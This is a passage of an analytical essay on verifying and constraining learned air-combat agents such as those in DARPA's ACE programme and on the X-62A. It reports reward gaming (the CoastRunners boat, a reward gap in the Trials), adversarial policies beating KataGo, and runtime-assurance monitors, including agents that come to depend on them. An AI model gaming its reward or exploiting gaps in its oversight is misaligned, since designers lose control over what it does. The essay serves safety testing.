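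Specification gaming means scoring well on the reward as written, but in a way its designers did not intend. DeMay and colleagues describe such behaviour as "not in the spirit of the game". In the best-known case, OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress round it. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players on average.

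Someone with the scoring rule and a map of the targets could have predicted this by listing the behaviours the designers wanted and those they would have hated to see, then checking whether each one changed the score. This method needs only the reward and the simulator's rules, so it can be used before any training. It produces a list of behaviours the agent might learn.

The Trials' simulator came with a reward that Pope and colleagues give as the opponent's damage averaged over 300 seconds. This reward has the same kind of gap, because the final counted kills and treated a fight that ran out of time as a draw.

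Suppose an agent earns nothing if it is destroyed, and after 10 seconds it has done 0.6 damage. If it flies away and survives until time runs out, its reward is 0.6 × 290/300, or 0.58. If it stays, it earns about 0.95 for destroying the opponent at 20 seconds and zero for losing. If its chance of winning is p, staying is worth 0.95p on average, which exceeds 0.58 only when p is above 61%. An agent with a 55% chance would therefore earn more on average by flying away, even though a draw earned it no kill. This mismatch between reward and kills takes ten minutes to find, though it may never have affected a fight, because teams could replace the reward and Lockheed Martin did.

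Whether Falco's head-on attack was specification gaming depends on whose intentions count. Heron wanted to win, and it did so with this attack. DARPA also wanted to know whether agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, and a fight that ends after two or three frontal passes is poor evidence that they can.

Designers who notice a gap in a reward can try to close it. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives its attack policy a larger reward the closer it is to directly behind the enemy at the moment of the kill. This should discourage frontal attacks in that simulation, where the cannon destroys a target almost at once. The same reward would have left a new gap in the Trials, where damage built up gradually. An agent could have removed nearly all of the opponent's health from the front, then moved behind it for the last hit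 and received the full reward.

Someone who reads only the reward will also miss tactics that depend on other parts of the task. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated drone to catch another drone in a net, in an arena 8 metres square and 5 metres high. The pursuer learned to face its target because the net then presented a larger area, although no term in the reward enforced this. It also learned to catch with either side of the net, so it didn't have to turn round to catch an evader that had slipped behind it. Someone who knew the net's shape and that both sides counted could probably have predicted both habits.

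The evader's feints would have been much harder to predict. A feint works only against a pursuer that has learned to react, so its value depends on how much the pursuer has learned, which the reward formula does not specify. By Darcey's account, Falco's head-on attack also depended on its opponents' progress, becoming dominant once the league's agents were too good to be tracked from behind.

### Training an opponent to exploit the agent

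Engineers can freeze a trained agent's policy and train a second agent solely to beat it. This second agent, often called an exploiter or adversary, does not have to be good at the task in general. Engineers need only a copy of the first agent, a simulator and enough computing time, and they can replay the resulting fights.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The adversaries did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the trick and use it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

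KataGo had become superhuman mainly by playing itself. A program that trains this way faces an opponent that shares its strengths, and may seldom face a weak player with one effective tactic. A league of varied agents like Heron's should reduce this problem, but even 102 agents cover only a small part of what an opponent could try.

Wang and colleagues found that the central weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist the attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Adam Gleave and others from the same group tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

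Engineers could reward the exploiter whenever the air combat agent came within 500 feet of it or dropped below 1,000 feet. The exploiter would then look for ways to provoke unsafe flying, regardless of who won the fight. It would quickly have found that Heron's earlier agents tended to dive below the minimum altitude when on the defensive. Banger did something similar against Falco. He lost four fights before he found a manoeuvre that delayed its attack, whereas an exploiter could have flown millions of fights.

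Exploiters show how an agent behaves against an opponent trying to break it, which may be very different from how it ordinarily fights. Some of what they find will be flaws in the simulator that no enemy could use in the air. If an exploiter finds nothing, that is weak evidence of safety, because some of the Go defences also held until somebody trained a new adversary.

The Go attack also worked on other superhuman programs without any further training. An enemy without a copy of the agent might therefore find a usable trick by attacking an agent of its own. Dogfighting agents could be less vulnerable than Go programs, since the physics of an aircraft rules out most strange positions, but that is an untested guess.

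### Searching for the likeliest failure

An exploiter will use any trick that works, however improbable. Safety engineers usually care more about failures that are likely to occur, which adaptive stress testing searches for. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing ACAS X at the time, and the testers reported their findings to its developers.

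The tester first defines a failure, here a near mid-air collision. A learning program then controls everything in the simulation that the tested system does not, such as how the other aircraft manoeuvres. It earns a reward for causing a failure and loses points for each event it uses, with less probable events losing it more. The penalty is usually the logarithm of the event's probability, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose one route to a near-collision needs a single event with a chance of 1 in 1,000, while another needs six ordinary turns, each with a chance of 1 in 2. The first scores ln(1/1000), or −6.9. The second has a combined chance of 1 in 64 and scores −4.2, so the search favours it.

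The testers tried encounters between two aircraft and between three. They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was to replace, by running both in the same encounters and looking for differences. Engineers who reprogram an agent almost daily could use the same method to search for a situation in which today's version comes too close to its opponent and yesterday's did not.

Other work suggests that the search is efficient. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, used a form of tree search, which explores sequences of events branch by branch, to look for inconsistencies in the sideways path that an airliner's navigation computer predicts. They found more failures than the baseline methods did, and likelier ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement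 learning found likelier failures than tree search, with less effort, when testing self-driving cars.

The search can find only events that someone has defined as failures. If failure means passing within 500 feet, it can find those passes. It would not have reported Have Remy's nauseating left turn unless someone had counted negative g as a failure. The method is most useful for rare events. Falco made head-on passes in nearly every fight, so anyone could find them by watching two or three fights.

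Years of radar records show how airliners and private aircraft behave when they meet, so a tester in civil aviation can sensibly estimate the probability of a turn. No such records exist for an enemy pilot in a future war. A tester could use the habits of friendly pilots instead, but Banger's habits came from training rules that an enemy may not share, and the search would then assign a low probability to an attack the enemy favours.

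### Explaining what an agent has learned

Engineers can also try to work out why an agent acts as it does and use the explanation to predict what it will do next. Javorsek, who by 2022 had moved from ACE to directing US operational tests of the F-35 fighter, saw a trade-off between explainability and novelty. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022), a briefing to an aviation audience, he rated simple rule-based autopilots as very predictable and capable of no novelty. He said agents that learn everything by deep reinforcement learning had "high potential for novelty" and "very little explainability". He favoured hybrids, which he placed between the two.

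With a hybrid such as PHANG-MAN, an engineer could use a log of the selector's choices to see when the aggressive shooter was flying the aircraft. The log would not show why the shooter made a particular turn, because the shooter is still a neural network.

Saldiran and colleagues address the second problem in *Towards Global Explainability of Artificial Intelligence Agent Tactics in Close Air Combat*. They use reward decomposition. Where an ordinary critic network estimates only the total reward that should follow an action, a decomposed critic estimates a separate number for each part of the reward, and the parts add up to the total:

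Q = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₖ.

Suppose that an agent is nose-to-nose with its opponent and can either keep aiming or break off. These invented figures show the critic's estimates.

| Part of the reward | Keep aiming | Break off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own gun hits | 0.50 | 0.10 | +0.40 |
| Opponent's gun hits | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Flying too low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 |

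The agent keeps aiming because the expected gain from its own hits exceeds the expected loss from the opponent's. An engineer can also see that the table has no row for collisions, so the risk of a collision can't affect the choice.

Saldiran and colleagues repeat this across many situations, grouped into tactical regions, to find which part of the reward dominates in each. They report that the method identifies the strengths and weaknesses of an agent's tactics in different situations. However, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the analysts define the regions beforehand. If their region for frontal attacks runs from 3,000 feet down to zero, averaging may hide an unusual habit in the last 800 feet, such as the one PHANG-MAN had. The estimates also come from the critic, whose predictions can be wrong.

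An easier check is to change one fact about a situation and see whether the agent's choice changes. PHANG-MAN's networks never received the opponent's health, so varying it from 1 to 0.01 would have left the control inputs identical. An engineer who tried this before the final could have caught the flaw that made the agent waste near-victories. The same check on the angle of attack would show whether an agent's choices depend on which side of its target it is on.

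Both of these methods examine one aircraft at a time. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) reviews existing explanation methods and adapts them to simulated battles between several aircraft. Decisions in these battles are harder to explain because a good result for one aircraft may be due to what another did.

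Engineers can also classify an agent's behaviour without explaining it. A program could describe each gun attack in the agent's replays by its range, angle and closing speed, then group similar attacks. For Falco, one large group would have been attacks from near 180 degrees off the opponent's tail. This produces a catalogue of tactics and their frequencies, which is close to what a safety pilot wants. But the catalogue covers only tactics in the replays. If the practice opponents never climb out of plane as Banger did, it will have no entry for the agent's response.

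### What ACE measured in its pilots

ACE put much of its effort into human trust in autonomy. DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution* says the programme aims to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust" in the performance of combat autonomy. Predicting how much a pilot will trust an agent is a different task from testing whether the pilot can predict what it will do.

Most of the flights used the L-29 jets of the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, had nine pilots take part in nine short combat scenarios in the air. Each pilot worked on a separate mission task while monitoring an agent flying the aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often the pilots disengaged the agent, how they divided their gaze between the agent and the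 task, and how hard they were working. They checked these measures against conventional trust questionnaires.

A pilot who keeps looking up from the task presumably trusts the agent less, which may be a mistake or good judgement, depending on the agent. Highland and colleagues measured trust but left it to later work to determine when it was appropriate, too high or too low. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, studied which features of a fight raise or lower the pilot's workload, including the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions. Workload might well jump in a close head-on pass, but that would show that the pilot was alarmed, not necessarily surprised.

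SoarTech, one of the eight firms in the Trials, led the first phase of the trust work. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, the firm measured and modelled pilots' trust in that phase, and the next step was to compare that trust with the agent's real ability. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (2022), by SoarTech's Glenn Taylor, sets out how to make the comparison. It uses a definition with three probabilities: the agent's chance of success, the pilot's chance of success by hand, and the pilot's estimate of the agent's chance. Pilots trust an agent too much if they think it is better than they are when it is worse, and too little in the opposite case.

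For example, a pilot who would win 60% of fights might believe the agent would win 70%. If the agent would actually win 50%, the pilot trusts it too much. If it would win 61%, the pilot's trust counts as acceptable despite the nine-point overestimate, because handing over control is still the right decision.

The definition covers only whether an agent will succeed, not how. After four fights, Banger had good reason to expect Falco to beat him again, and he would have been right, but this did not tell him which way Falco would turn. Conversely, a pilot who correctly expects an agent to fly straight at an opponent may trust it less for that reason and take over.

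Taylor describes a cockpit display that addressed a related problem, predicting the agent's next turn. It was meant to show the turn's direction and strength a few seconds ahead, with a spoken warning of high g, but was not fully working when pilots evaluated the system. It relied on agents to forecast their own behaviour, and they could reconsider their plans several times a second, faster than a pilot could follow. A second display showed the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. This estimate was to come from a separate assessor rather than the agent, and it proved hard to calculate.

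Later studies mostly concerned attention. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested an aid that helped pilots divide their attention between the agent and their other tasks. With the aid, pilots did better at those tasks, trusted the agent more and had a lower mental workload. But the agents in this experiment "were simulated to be in control", so the rise in trust is evidence about the aid, with little bearing on whether an agent deserved that trust. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner*, reports that Smith also flew in the Iowa laboratory's 30-day deployment to Edwards in 2024, where the L-29s supported a project on trust called Have Fortitude.

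The Trust Capstone of January 2023 sounds like the most relevant study. DARPA held it in simulators at the Test Pilot School "to gauge pilot-agent alignment" and planned trust flights in the X-62A for later that year. DARPA does not appear to have published the Capstone's results. If alignment meant that pilot and agent would choose the same manoeuvre, the Capstone may have come close to measuring how well pilots could predict what the agent would do.

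The published measures cover attention, workload, intervention and opinion, but not how often a pilot correctly predicts the agent's next manoeuvre. It is therefore unknown whether pilots who trusted the agent more were also better at predicting it. In a simple experiment, researchers could pause a simulated fight, ask the pilot what the agent will do in the next three seconds, and compare the accuracy of the answers with the pilot's trust rating. If the pilots who trusted the agent most predicted it no better than the others, a high trust rating would be poor evidence that a pilot could foresee its tactics.

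There is some reason to expect that result. After about an hour in the X-62A in May 2024, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the still-learning AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war, according to Fortune (2024). An hour is much too short to learn how often an agent does something unusual.

### What a clean record can prove

How many trials would be enough? Suppose that an agent breaks a rule in a fraction p of its trials, and that the trials are independent. The chance that n trials pass without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that would make such a clean record a 1-in-20 event:

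(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n.

| Trials without a violation | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

ACE made 21 test flights by September 2023, and a member of the project said that none violated the training rules. Even if each flight were one independent trial of the same agent, the true violation rate could be as high as 13%. To show that violations occur in fewer than one trial in 10,000, the programme would need about 30,000 trials without a violation, or 1,500 flights at 20 trials per flight. The X-62A made 12 flights in 16 days in December 2022. At that pace, 1,500 flights would take five and a half years.

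Javorsek made the same point with cars. He quoted an estimate that a self-driving car would need 275 million miles to prove itself as trustworthy as a human driver. This fits the formula, since 3 divided by 275 million is about 1.1 per 100 million, roughly the number of deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. For the equivalent step in air combat, he said the Air Force had one aircraft and "very few" flight hours. He wanted to convert whole squadrons of crewed jets to collect thousands of hours. That would help, but even after 5,000 hours without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as one every 1,700 hours or so.

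However, several teams supplied agents and engineers kept changing the software during the campaign, so the 21 flights were not 21 trials of one system. If the last version flew only three times, its record would be consistent with a rate as high as 63%. Engineers can count the earlier flights as evidence about that version only if they can show that their changes did not affect the behaviour in question, which is difficult when a neural network produces it.

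Each flight contains many fights, so there were many more than 21 trials, but fights in the same flight share an agent, a crew, the weather and often a starting position. If they all tend to go the same way, 20 of them may provide little more evidence than one. Many of the fights were also against simulated opponents, and the nose-to-nose passes with a crewed F-16 came only at the end, after gentler set-ups, so the riskiest situation probably had the fewest trials.

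Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the agent during the dogfights. This strengthens the record, because it means the pilots were not preventing violations by stepping in first. Outsiders can't make even this rough a calculation for the agents' success in combat, because officials told Breaking Defense that they were withholding the win-loss ratio for national security reasons.

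An enemy who adapts weakens the bound in a way that more flights can't repair. The formula assumes that future fights will resemble past ones, and an enemy will try to make sure that they don't. Suppose that an agent has flown 10,000 fights against ordinary opponents without a failure, which limits its failure rate to 0.03%. Suppose also that a trick exists that defeats it 97% of the time, as with KataGo. If opponents use the trick in a fraction q of fights, the overall failure rate is at most

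0.0003 × (1 − q) + 0.97 × q.

When q is 1%, the rate is about 1%, more than 30 times the bound. An enemy who learns the trick can raise q to nearly 100%. The 10,000 clean fights were good evidence only about the opponents in them.

Javorsek drew a flowchart for deciding whether a system is suitable for flight testing. If engineers can predict its outputs from the physics, they test it in the ordinary way. If they can't predict its outputs at all but can bound them "with physical certainty", they may still test it, and they calculate the risk from the bound. If they can do neither, they have to redesign the test or the system until its outputs are bounded. An agent whose next turn nobody can predict could therefore be flight-tested, as long as something reliably limits where that turn can take the aircraft.

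## Holding a learned tactic inside set limits

Designers can limit where an unpredictable agent takes an aircraft by discouraging certain manoeuvres in training, restricting the agent's commands in flight, letting a separate program override them, or putting a pilot on board who can switch the agent off. The X-62A flew with several of these safeguards at once, which makes its clean record harder to interpret.

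### From penalties to a safety pilot

The easiest limit to impose is a penalty in training, but an agent will still break the rule if it gains more than the penalty takes away. Suppose a kill is worth 1 and pressing on into the 500-foot bubble raises the agent's chance of a kill by 30 percentage points. With a penalty of 0.2, the agent still gains 0.1 by doing so. With a penalty of 0.5 it loses 0.2, so it should learn to turn away, at least in situations that come up often enough in training.

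Engineers can also clamp the commands. If a control input u must stay between −1 and 1, the aircraft's computer sends max(−1, min(1, u)), so an input of 1.4 becomes 1. This works whatever the agent has learned, but only for quantities that a command sets more or less directly, such as the load in a turn. It doesn't prevent collisions, because two aircraft can hit each other in straight and level flight with every command within its limits.

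Runtime assurance can handle limits on position as well. A separate monitor watches the aircraft's state and the agent's commands, and overrides any command that would break a stated limit. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with a rescue by the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn of nearly 9 g, and his jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

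A monitor like this works whether a person or a neural network is flying. Hobbs and colleagues add that checking the monitor gets no harder as the agent becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the check each time they change the agent. This would have suited ACE, whose engineers changed their agents almost daily.

A safety pilot can react to dangers that nobody thought to write down, but needs time to do so. At a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, a half-second delay brings the aircraft 750 feet closer together. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a two-aircraft flight test, therefore includes buffer space for a safety pilot on either aircraft to recover after the test crosses a safety boundary.

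### What protected the X-62A

The X-62A's main protection was a system of "safety trips" that, according to The Air Current, was first proven in the late 1990s, long before the aircraft's agents existed, and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, who flew as a safety pilot for ACE, said that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. He said the school left the trips unchanged when it upgraded the jet, and that because of them every test flight counted as low risk, no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16.

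The War Zone instead describes the safety trips as part of the agents, with code that defines the permitted flight envelope, helps avoid collisions and restricts the use of weapons. The Air Current's version is more likely to be right, since it interviewed Gray, and a safeguard inside the agent would not be independent of it. But Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that ACE's team also wrote safety algorithms for the agents, so The War Zone may have used one name for two safeguards.

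| Safeguard | Use on the X-62A |
|---|---|
| Penalties and rules in training | Yes; ACE trained its agents to follow the training rules |
| Clamped commands | Yes, in separate tests with a human pilot in 2024; not documented for ACE's agents |
| Runtime assurance | Yes; the safety trips |
| Automatic collision avoidance | Yes, by The War Zone's account |
| Safety pilot | Yes, on every flight with an agent |

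According to DARPA's video, there were no violations of the training rules during the campaign, and Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews never had to take control from the agents in the earlier flights either. When Kendall flew in May 2024, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls during an hour of manoeuvres at up to 5 g, according to Task & Purpose.

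All of these statements would still be true if the safety trips had disengaged the agent several times, because a trip works without a pilot pressing a switch. Nobody has published how often that happened. The record is also short, with Fortune counting only about two dozen similar flights between the first dogfight and May 2024. The flights hardly tested the 500-foot rule, since the aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet. This may be because the agents had learned to keep clear or because the test plan kept them apart.

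### A backup controller that takes over

The simplest form of runtime assurance switches between two controllers. Let x be the state, meaning the positions, speeds and attitudes of the aircraft at one moment. The agent's command is u_des (the desired command), the backup controller's is u_b, and the one that reaches the aircraft is u_act. The safety function h(x) is zero or more if the backup controller can still keep the aircraft within the limit, and negative if it can't.

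For the 500-foot rule, h(x) must account for whether the aircraft can still turn away in time, as well as the distance between them. If h(x) were only the distance minus 500, it would be 500 for two aircraft flying nose to nose 1,000 feet apart, well inside the limit, even though they would pass each other in two-thirds of a second. A 9 g turn would move one of them only 64 feet sideways in that time, and clearing the other by 500 feet would take a 70 g turn. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which is no longer safe even though it has not hit the wall.

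h must therefore depend on what the aircraft can still do. Engineers can calculate it by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the present state and recording the smallest margin along the way. The manoeuvre must end in something the aircraft can keep up indefinitely. A fighter can't stop as a car can, so engineers might use a level circle. Instead of simulating the manoeuvre in flight, they can work out all the safe states beforehand. This saves computing time in the air, but it is difficult for a complicated aircraft and tends to rule out some states that are safe.

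Let x′ be the state that the aircraft would reach if it carried out the agent's command for the next instant. The monitor then applies this rule:

u_act = u_des if h(x′) ≥ 0, and u_act = u_b otherwise.

If the aircraft starts in a safe state, it stays in one. At each step, either the agent's command leads to another state from which the backup works, or the backup takes over immediately from the current state, where it also works. This argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its commands, but it assumes that the simulation of the aircraft is accurate and that the monitor has the correct state.

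### A filter that changes the command as little as possible

A backup controller that abruptly takes over will interrupt whatever the agent is doing. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, use a filter that adjusts the command instead. Out of all possible commands u, it picks the one that minimises

‖u − u_des‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh(x).

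‖u − u_des‖ measures how far the command u is from the agent's own command, u_des; dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under u; and α is a positive number that sets how quickly the aircraft may use up its margin. Molnar and colleagues allow a more general function in place of αh and weight the parts of the command differently. If the agent's own command satisfies the condition, the filter does not change it.

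Suppose h is a margin in feet and α is 0.5 per second. A margin of 2,000 feet may shrink by up to 1,000 feet per second, but a margin of 200 feet may shrink by only 100. The margin after t seconds is therefore at least h(0) × e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. Shield AI's rule of thumb for closing speed was similar, but it worked through training rather than a filter.

The guarantee may not hold in a dogfight, because the basic filter puts no limit on the size of its commands and may command a turn that the aircraft can't make. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that capping these commands voids the formal guarantee, and in their simulations they tuned the controllers to keep the commands reasonable. Tuning would not be enough close to an opponent, where a filter could command 70 g.

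*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) warns that filters of this type can chatter and that solving a minimisation in flight takes computing time. It favours switching to a backup controller when computing power is scarce, though it also proposes a method of that kind.

### Guardrails on the X-62A

In September 2024 the Test Pilot School flew a system called Guardrails on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a method that neither switches nor solves a minimisation. It blends the two commands:

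u_act = (1 − λ)u_des + λu_b, where λ = e^(−βh) when h is positive and 1 otherwise.

The number β sets how early the backup begins to take effect. If β were 0.01 per foot, for example, the backup would supply less than 1% of the command at a margin of 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet and all of it at zero. The backup manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary without losing height.

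A human pilot supplied u_des in these tests and deliberately tried to break the limits. The limits included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a geofence (a line on the map that the aircraft must not cross), and a load between 0.2 and 4 g. In one test the pilot spent ten minutes repeatedly trying to break several limits. Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points across five flights.

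The load did go past its limits, but only by fractions of a g. Guardrails clamped the commanded load, and the aircraft responded less simply than the model assumed. The jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them, because control kept shifting between the pilot and the backup. Strengthening the backup would have reduced this, but at the cost of the pilot's authority. (Singletary runs a company that sells such systems.)

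The tests show that a monitor of this kind can keep a fast jet inside fixed boundaries even when someone is trying to cross them, but a boundary that moves with an opponent is harder to enforce. Guardrails did not supervise a learned agent or have to avoid another aircraft in these flights, which Singletary and colleagues leave to future work.

### What the 500-foot rule does to a head-on pass

The following arithmetic is simplified and doesn't come from any flight test. Two aircraft fly straight at each other at 750 feet per second each. One starts a turn instantly and the other flies straight on. With a sideways acceleration of a, the turning aircraft moves ½at² sideways in t seconds, so to pass 500 feet clear it needs

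t = √(2 × 500/a).

At 9 g, a is about 290 feet per second squared and t is 1.86 seconds. Closing at 1,500 feet per second, the aircraft cover about 2,800 feet in that time, which is the break-off distance. A monitor could therefore set h(x) to d − 2,800 for this encounter, where d is the distance between the aircraft in feet.

Under the Trials' scoring, an attacker that keeps perfect aim from 3,000 feet down to d, at a closing speed of v, does damage of

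(3000 − d)² / (5000v).

If both aircraft turn away in opposite directions, each needs to move only 250 feet sideways, so the break can come later. The damage in the table compares with 0.83 for a complete pass. (For two 9 g turns, following the curved paths exactly adds some 60 feet to the break-off distance and lowers the damage to about an eighth.)

| Available turn | Break-off distance, one aircraft turns (feet) | Damage | Break-off distance, both turn away (feet) | Damage |
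|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 g | 2,790 | 0.006 | 1,970 | 0.14 |
| 6.8 g | 3,210 | 0 | 2,270 | 0.07 |
| 4 g | 4,180 | 0 | 2,960 | Under 0.001 |

The middle row uses the limit in the Test Pilot School's old briefing on the X-62A, and the last row uses the highest load in the Guardrails tests. At 6.8 g, an aircraft that has to do all the turning itself must break off before its gun can reach the target.

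The same distance limit removes most of the benefit of a head-on attack but barely affects an attack from behind. An attacker that stays 1,000 feet behind its target at the same speed does 0.8 damage per second and never comes near the limit. An engineer could have worked this out before any training and predicted that an agent trained under such a limit would have little reason to learn Falco's opening.

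The calculation depends on what the other aircraft does. If it turns towards the same side at the same rate, it cancels the sideways separation and the two may still collide. A monitor that allowed for this would have to keep its aircraft out of almost any head-on pass. The rule that each pilot gives way to the right avoids the problem in practice flights. The monitor also needs the distance and closing speed, which an enemy would not supply.

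### Training with the monitor switched on

If engineers intend to fly an agent with a monitor, they might reasonably train it with one. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to test the effect of doing so. The agents learned either to keep a pendulum upright or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The researchers compared several kinds of monitor, trained ten agents from different random starting points in each set-up, and tested the finished agents with the monitor on and off.

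The table gives the success rate of agents trained with PPO, the method Heron ended up using. In this set-up, a backup controller took over whenever a simulation run during the task showed it was needed.

| Task | Penalty when the monitor intervened | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
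| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The agents in the third row had come to depend on the monitor. If the monitor prevents every unsafe approach and the agent loses no reward when the monitor intervenes, training gives the agent no reason to slow down by itself. A penalty for each intervention reduced this dependence but did not eliminate it in two dimensions. Whether an agent became dependent varied with the random start, so an engineer would have to test the particular agent that is going to fly.

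Hamilton and colleagues found that agents turned out best overall when they were trained without a monitor but with a penalty for breaking the limits. When training has to be safe, as it would on a real aircraft, they recommend using a monitor and penalising the agent each time the monitor intervenes. ACE's agents learned in simulation, where a crash is harmless, so ACE had no safety reason to keep a monitor on during training.

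*Learning When to Act* (2026) is more favourable to monitors. It trained controllers for a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole and a small drone, and rewarded them for sending commands less often. Without the monitor and its penalty, the controllers had to send commands more often, and one measure of how far the drone strayed from its target tripled. The paper treats the monitor as a safety floor that the learned controller can use. A controller that uses the monitor this way may well depend on it, which is fine as long as the monitor is always there.

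Neither experiment involved air combat, where an opponent might learn to trigger the monitor. Still, they suggest an easy check for ACE's successors, which is to fly each agent in simulation with every safeguard off and count how often it breaks the rules. A low count would be far better evidence about the agent than an absence of violations with the safeguards on.

### Limits that the user sets

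The safety trips enforce the aircraft's own limits, while HAVE HOLIDAYS, a series of X-62A tests in April 2026, tested limits that the user chooses. Kohler describes "enhanced safety rules" to stop an autonomous aircraft from violating these "user-established operational limits". The same series put an outside supplier's agent on the aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, the supplier was not one of the large prime contractors.

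Testing the two together makes sense if the Air Force wants to fly software it did not write and may not be able to inspect. A monitor that works with any agent would let the Air Force set the same boundaries for every supplier. However, it has not published the rules, how they work or how often they intervened. Kohler reports only that the school tested the rules. Bennet (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*, goes further and describes the tests as demonstrating that the aircraft could follow an agent's commands within the user's limits.

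A user may also want to limit an agent for reasons other than safety, such as training, since a beginner learns little from an opponent that wins every fight in the first pass. EpiSci, one of the eight firms in the Trials, supplied an agent that combined learned behaviour with written rules. It controlled a simulated Chinese J-20 fighter, which a pilot fought during a flight and saw projected onto his visor. According to The Batch's *Phantom Menace*, EpiSci confirmed that it could restrict the agent to behaviour useful for training beginners, while the agent still reacted to the pilot's tactics and mistakes. "It wasn't kill-at-any-cost," said Chris Gentile, a vice-president of the company. This is the company's own account, without figures, and the opponent was a projection, so a collision with it could not hurt anyone. But it suggests that a developer can choose how a learned opponent fights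 without writing out every move.

### Which limits would apply in war

In war, an air force would probably keep the practice limits that stop a jet from hitting the ground or overstressing its airframe, since those dangers remain. An uncrewed jet could do without limits that protect only the people on board, such as those on negative g. The air force would be most likely to lift the 500-foot bubble and the ban on frontal gun attacks, since they exist for training. Hobbs and colleagues write that a monitor's designers have to consider the ability to turn it off.

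If the 500-foot limit stayed in force in war, an enemy who learned that an aircraft always breaks off at 2,800 feet could fly straight at it, wait for it to turn away, and follow it round. Lifting the limit would create a different problem, depending on how the engineers imposed it. If the agent learned the rule through penalties, switching off a monitor wouldn't change how it fights. Engineers would have to retrain it, and the retrained agent would enter combat without the old one's flight record. If only the monitor enforced the rule, the agent's behaviour could change as soon as someone switched the monitor off, and the head-on attack might reappear in an aircraft that had never shown it in a practice flight.

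All of these limits concern distance, height, load or direction, which sensors can measure and engineers can turn into a safety function. Surrender is much harder to express this way. If an enemy aircraft flies straight and level and doesn't shoot back, its pilot may have given up, may be wounded or may not have seen the attacker, and the measured positions and speeds could be identical in each case. The backup action would be simple, since the attacking aircraft only has to hold its fire, but it is hard to calculate an h(x) that becomes negative at the right moment. Engineers could write a rule for an agreed surrender signal if a sensor could recognise it reliably at fighting distance, but an enemy could fake the signal.

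Kohler told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in the earlier dogfights, human operators locked onto the targets while the agent flew the aircraft. In the April 2026 intercepts, the agent locked onto the target itself.

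## What the law of armed conflict asks about a tactic nobody designed

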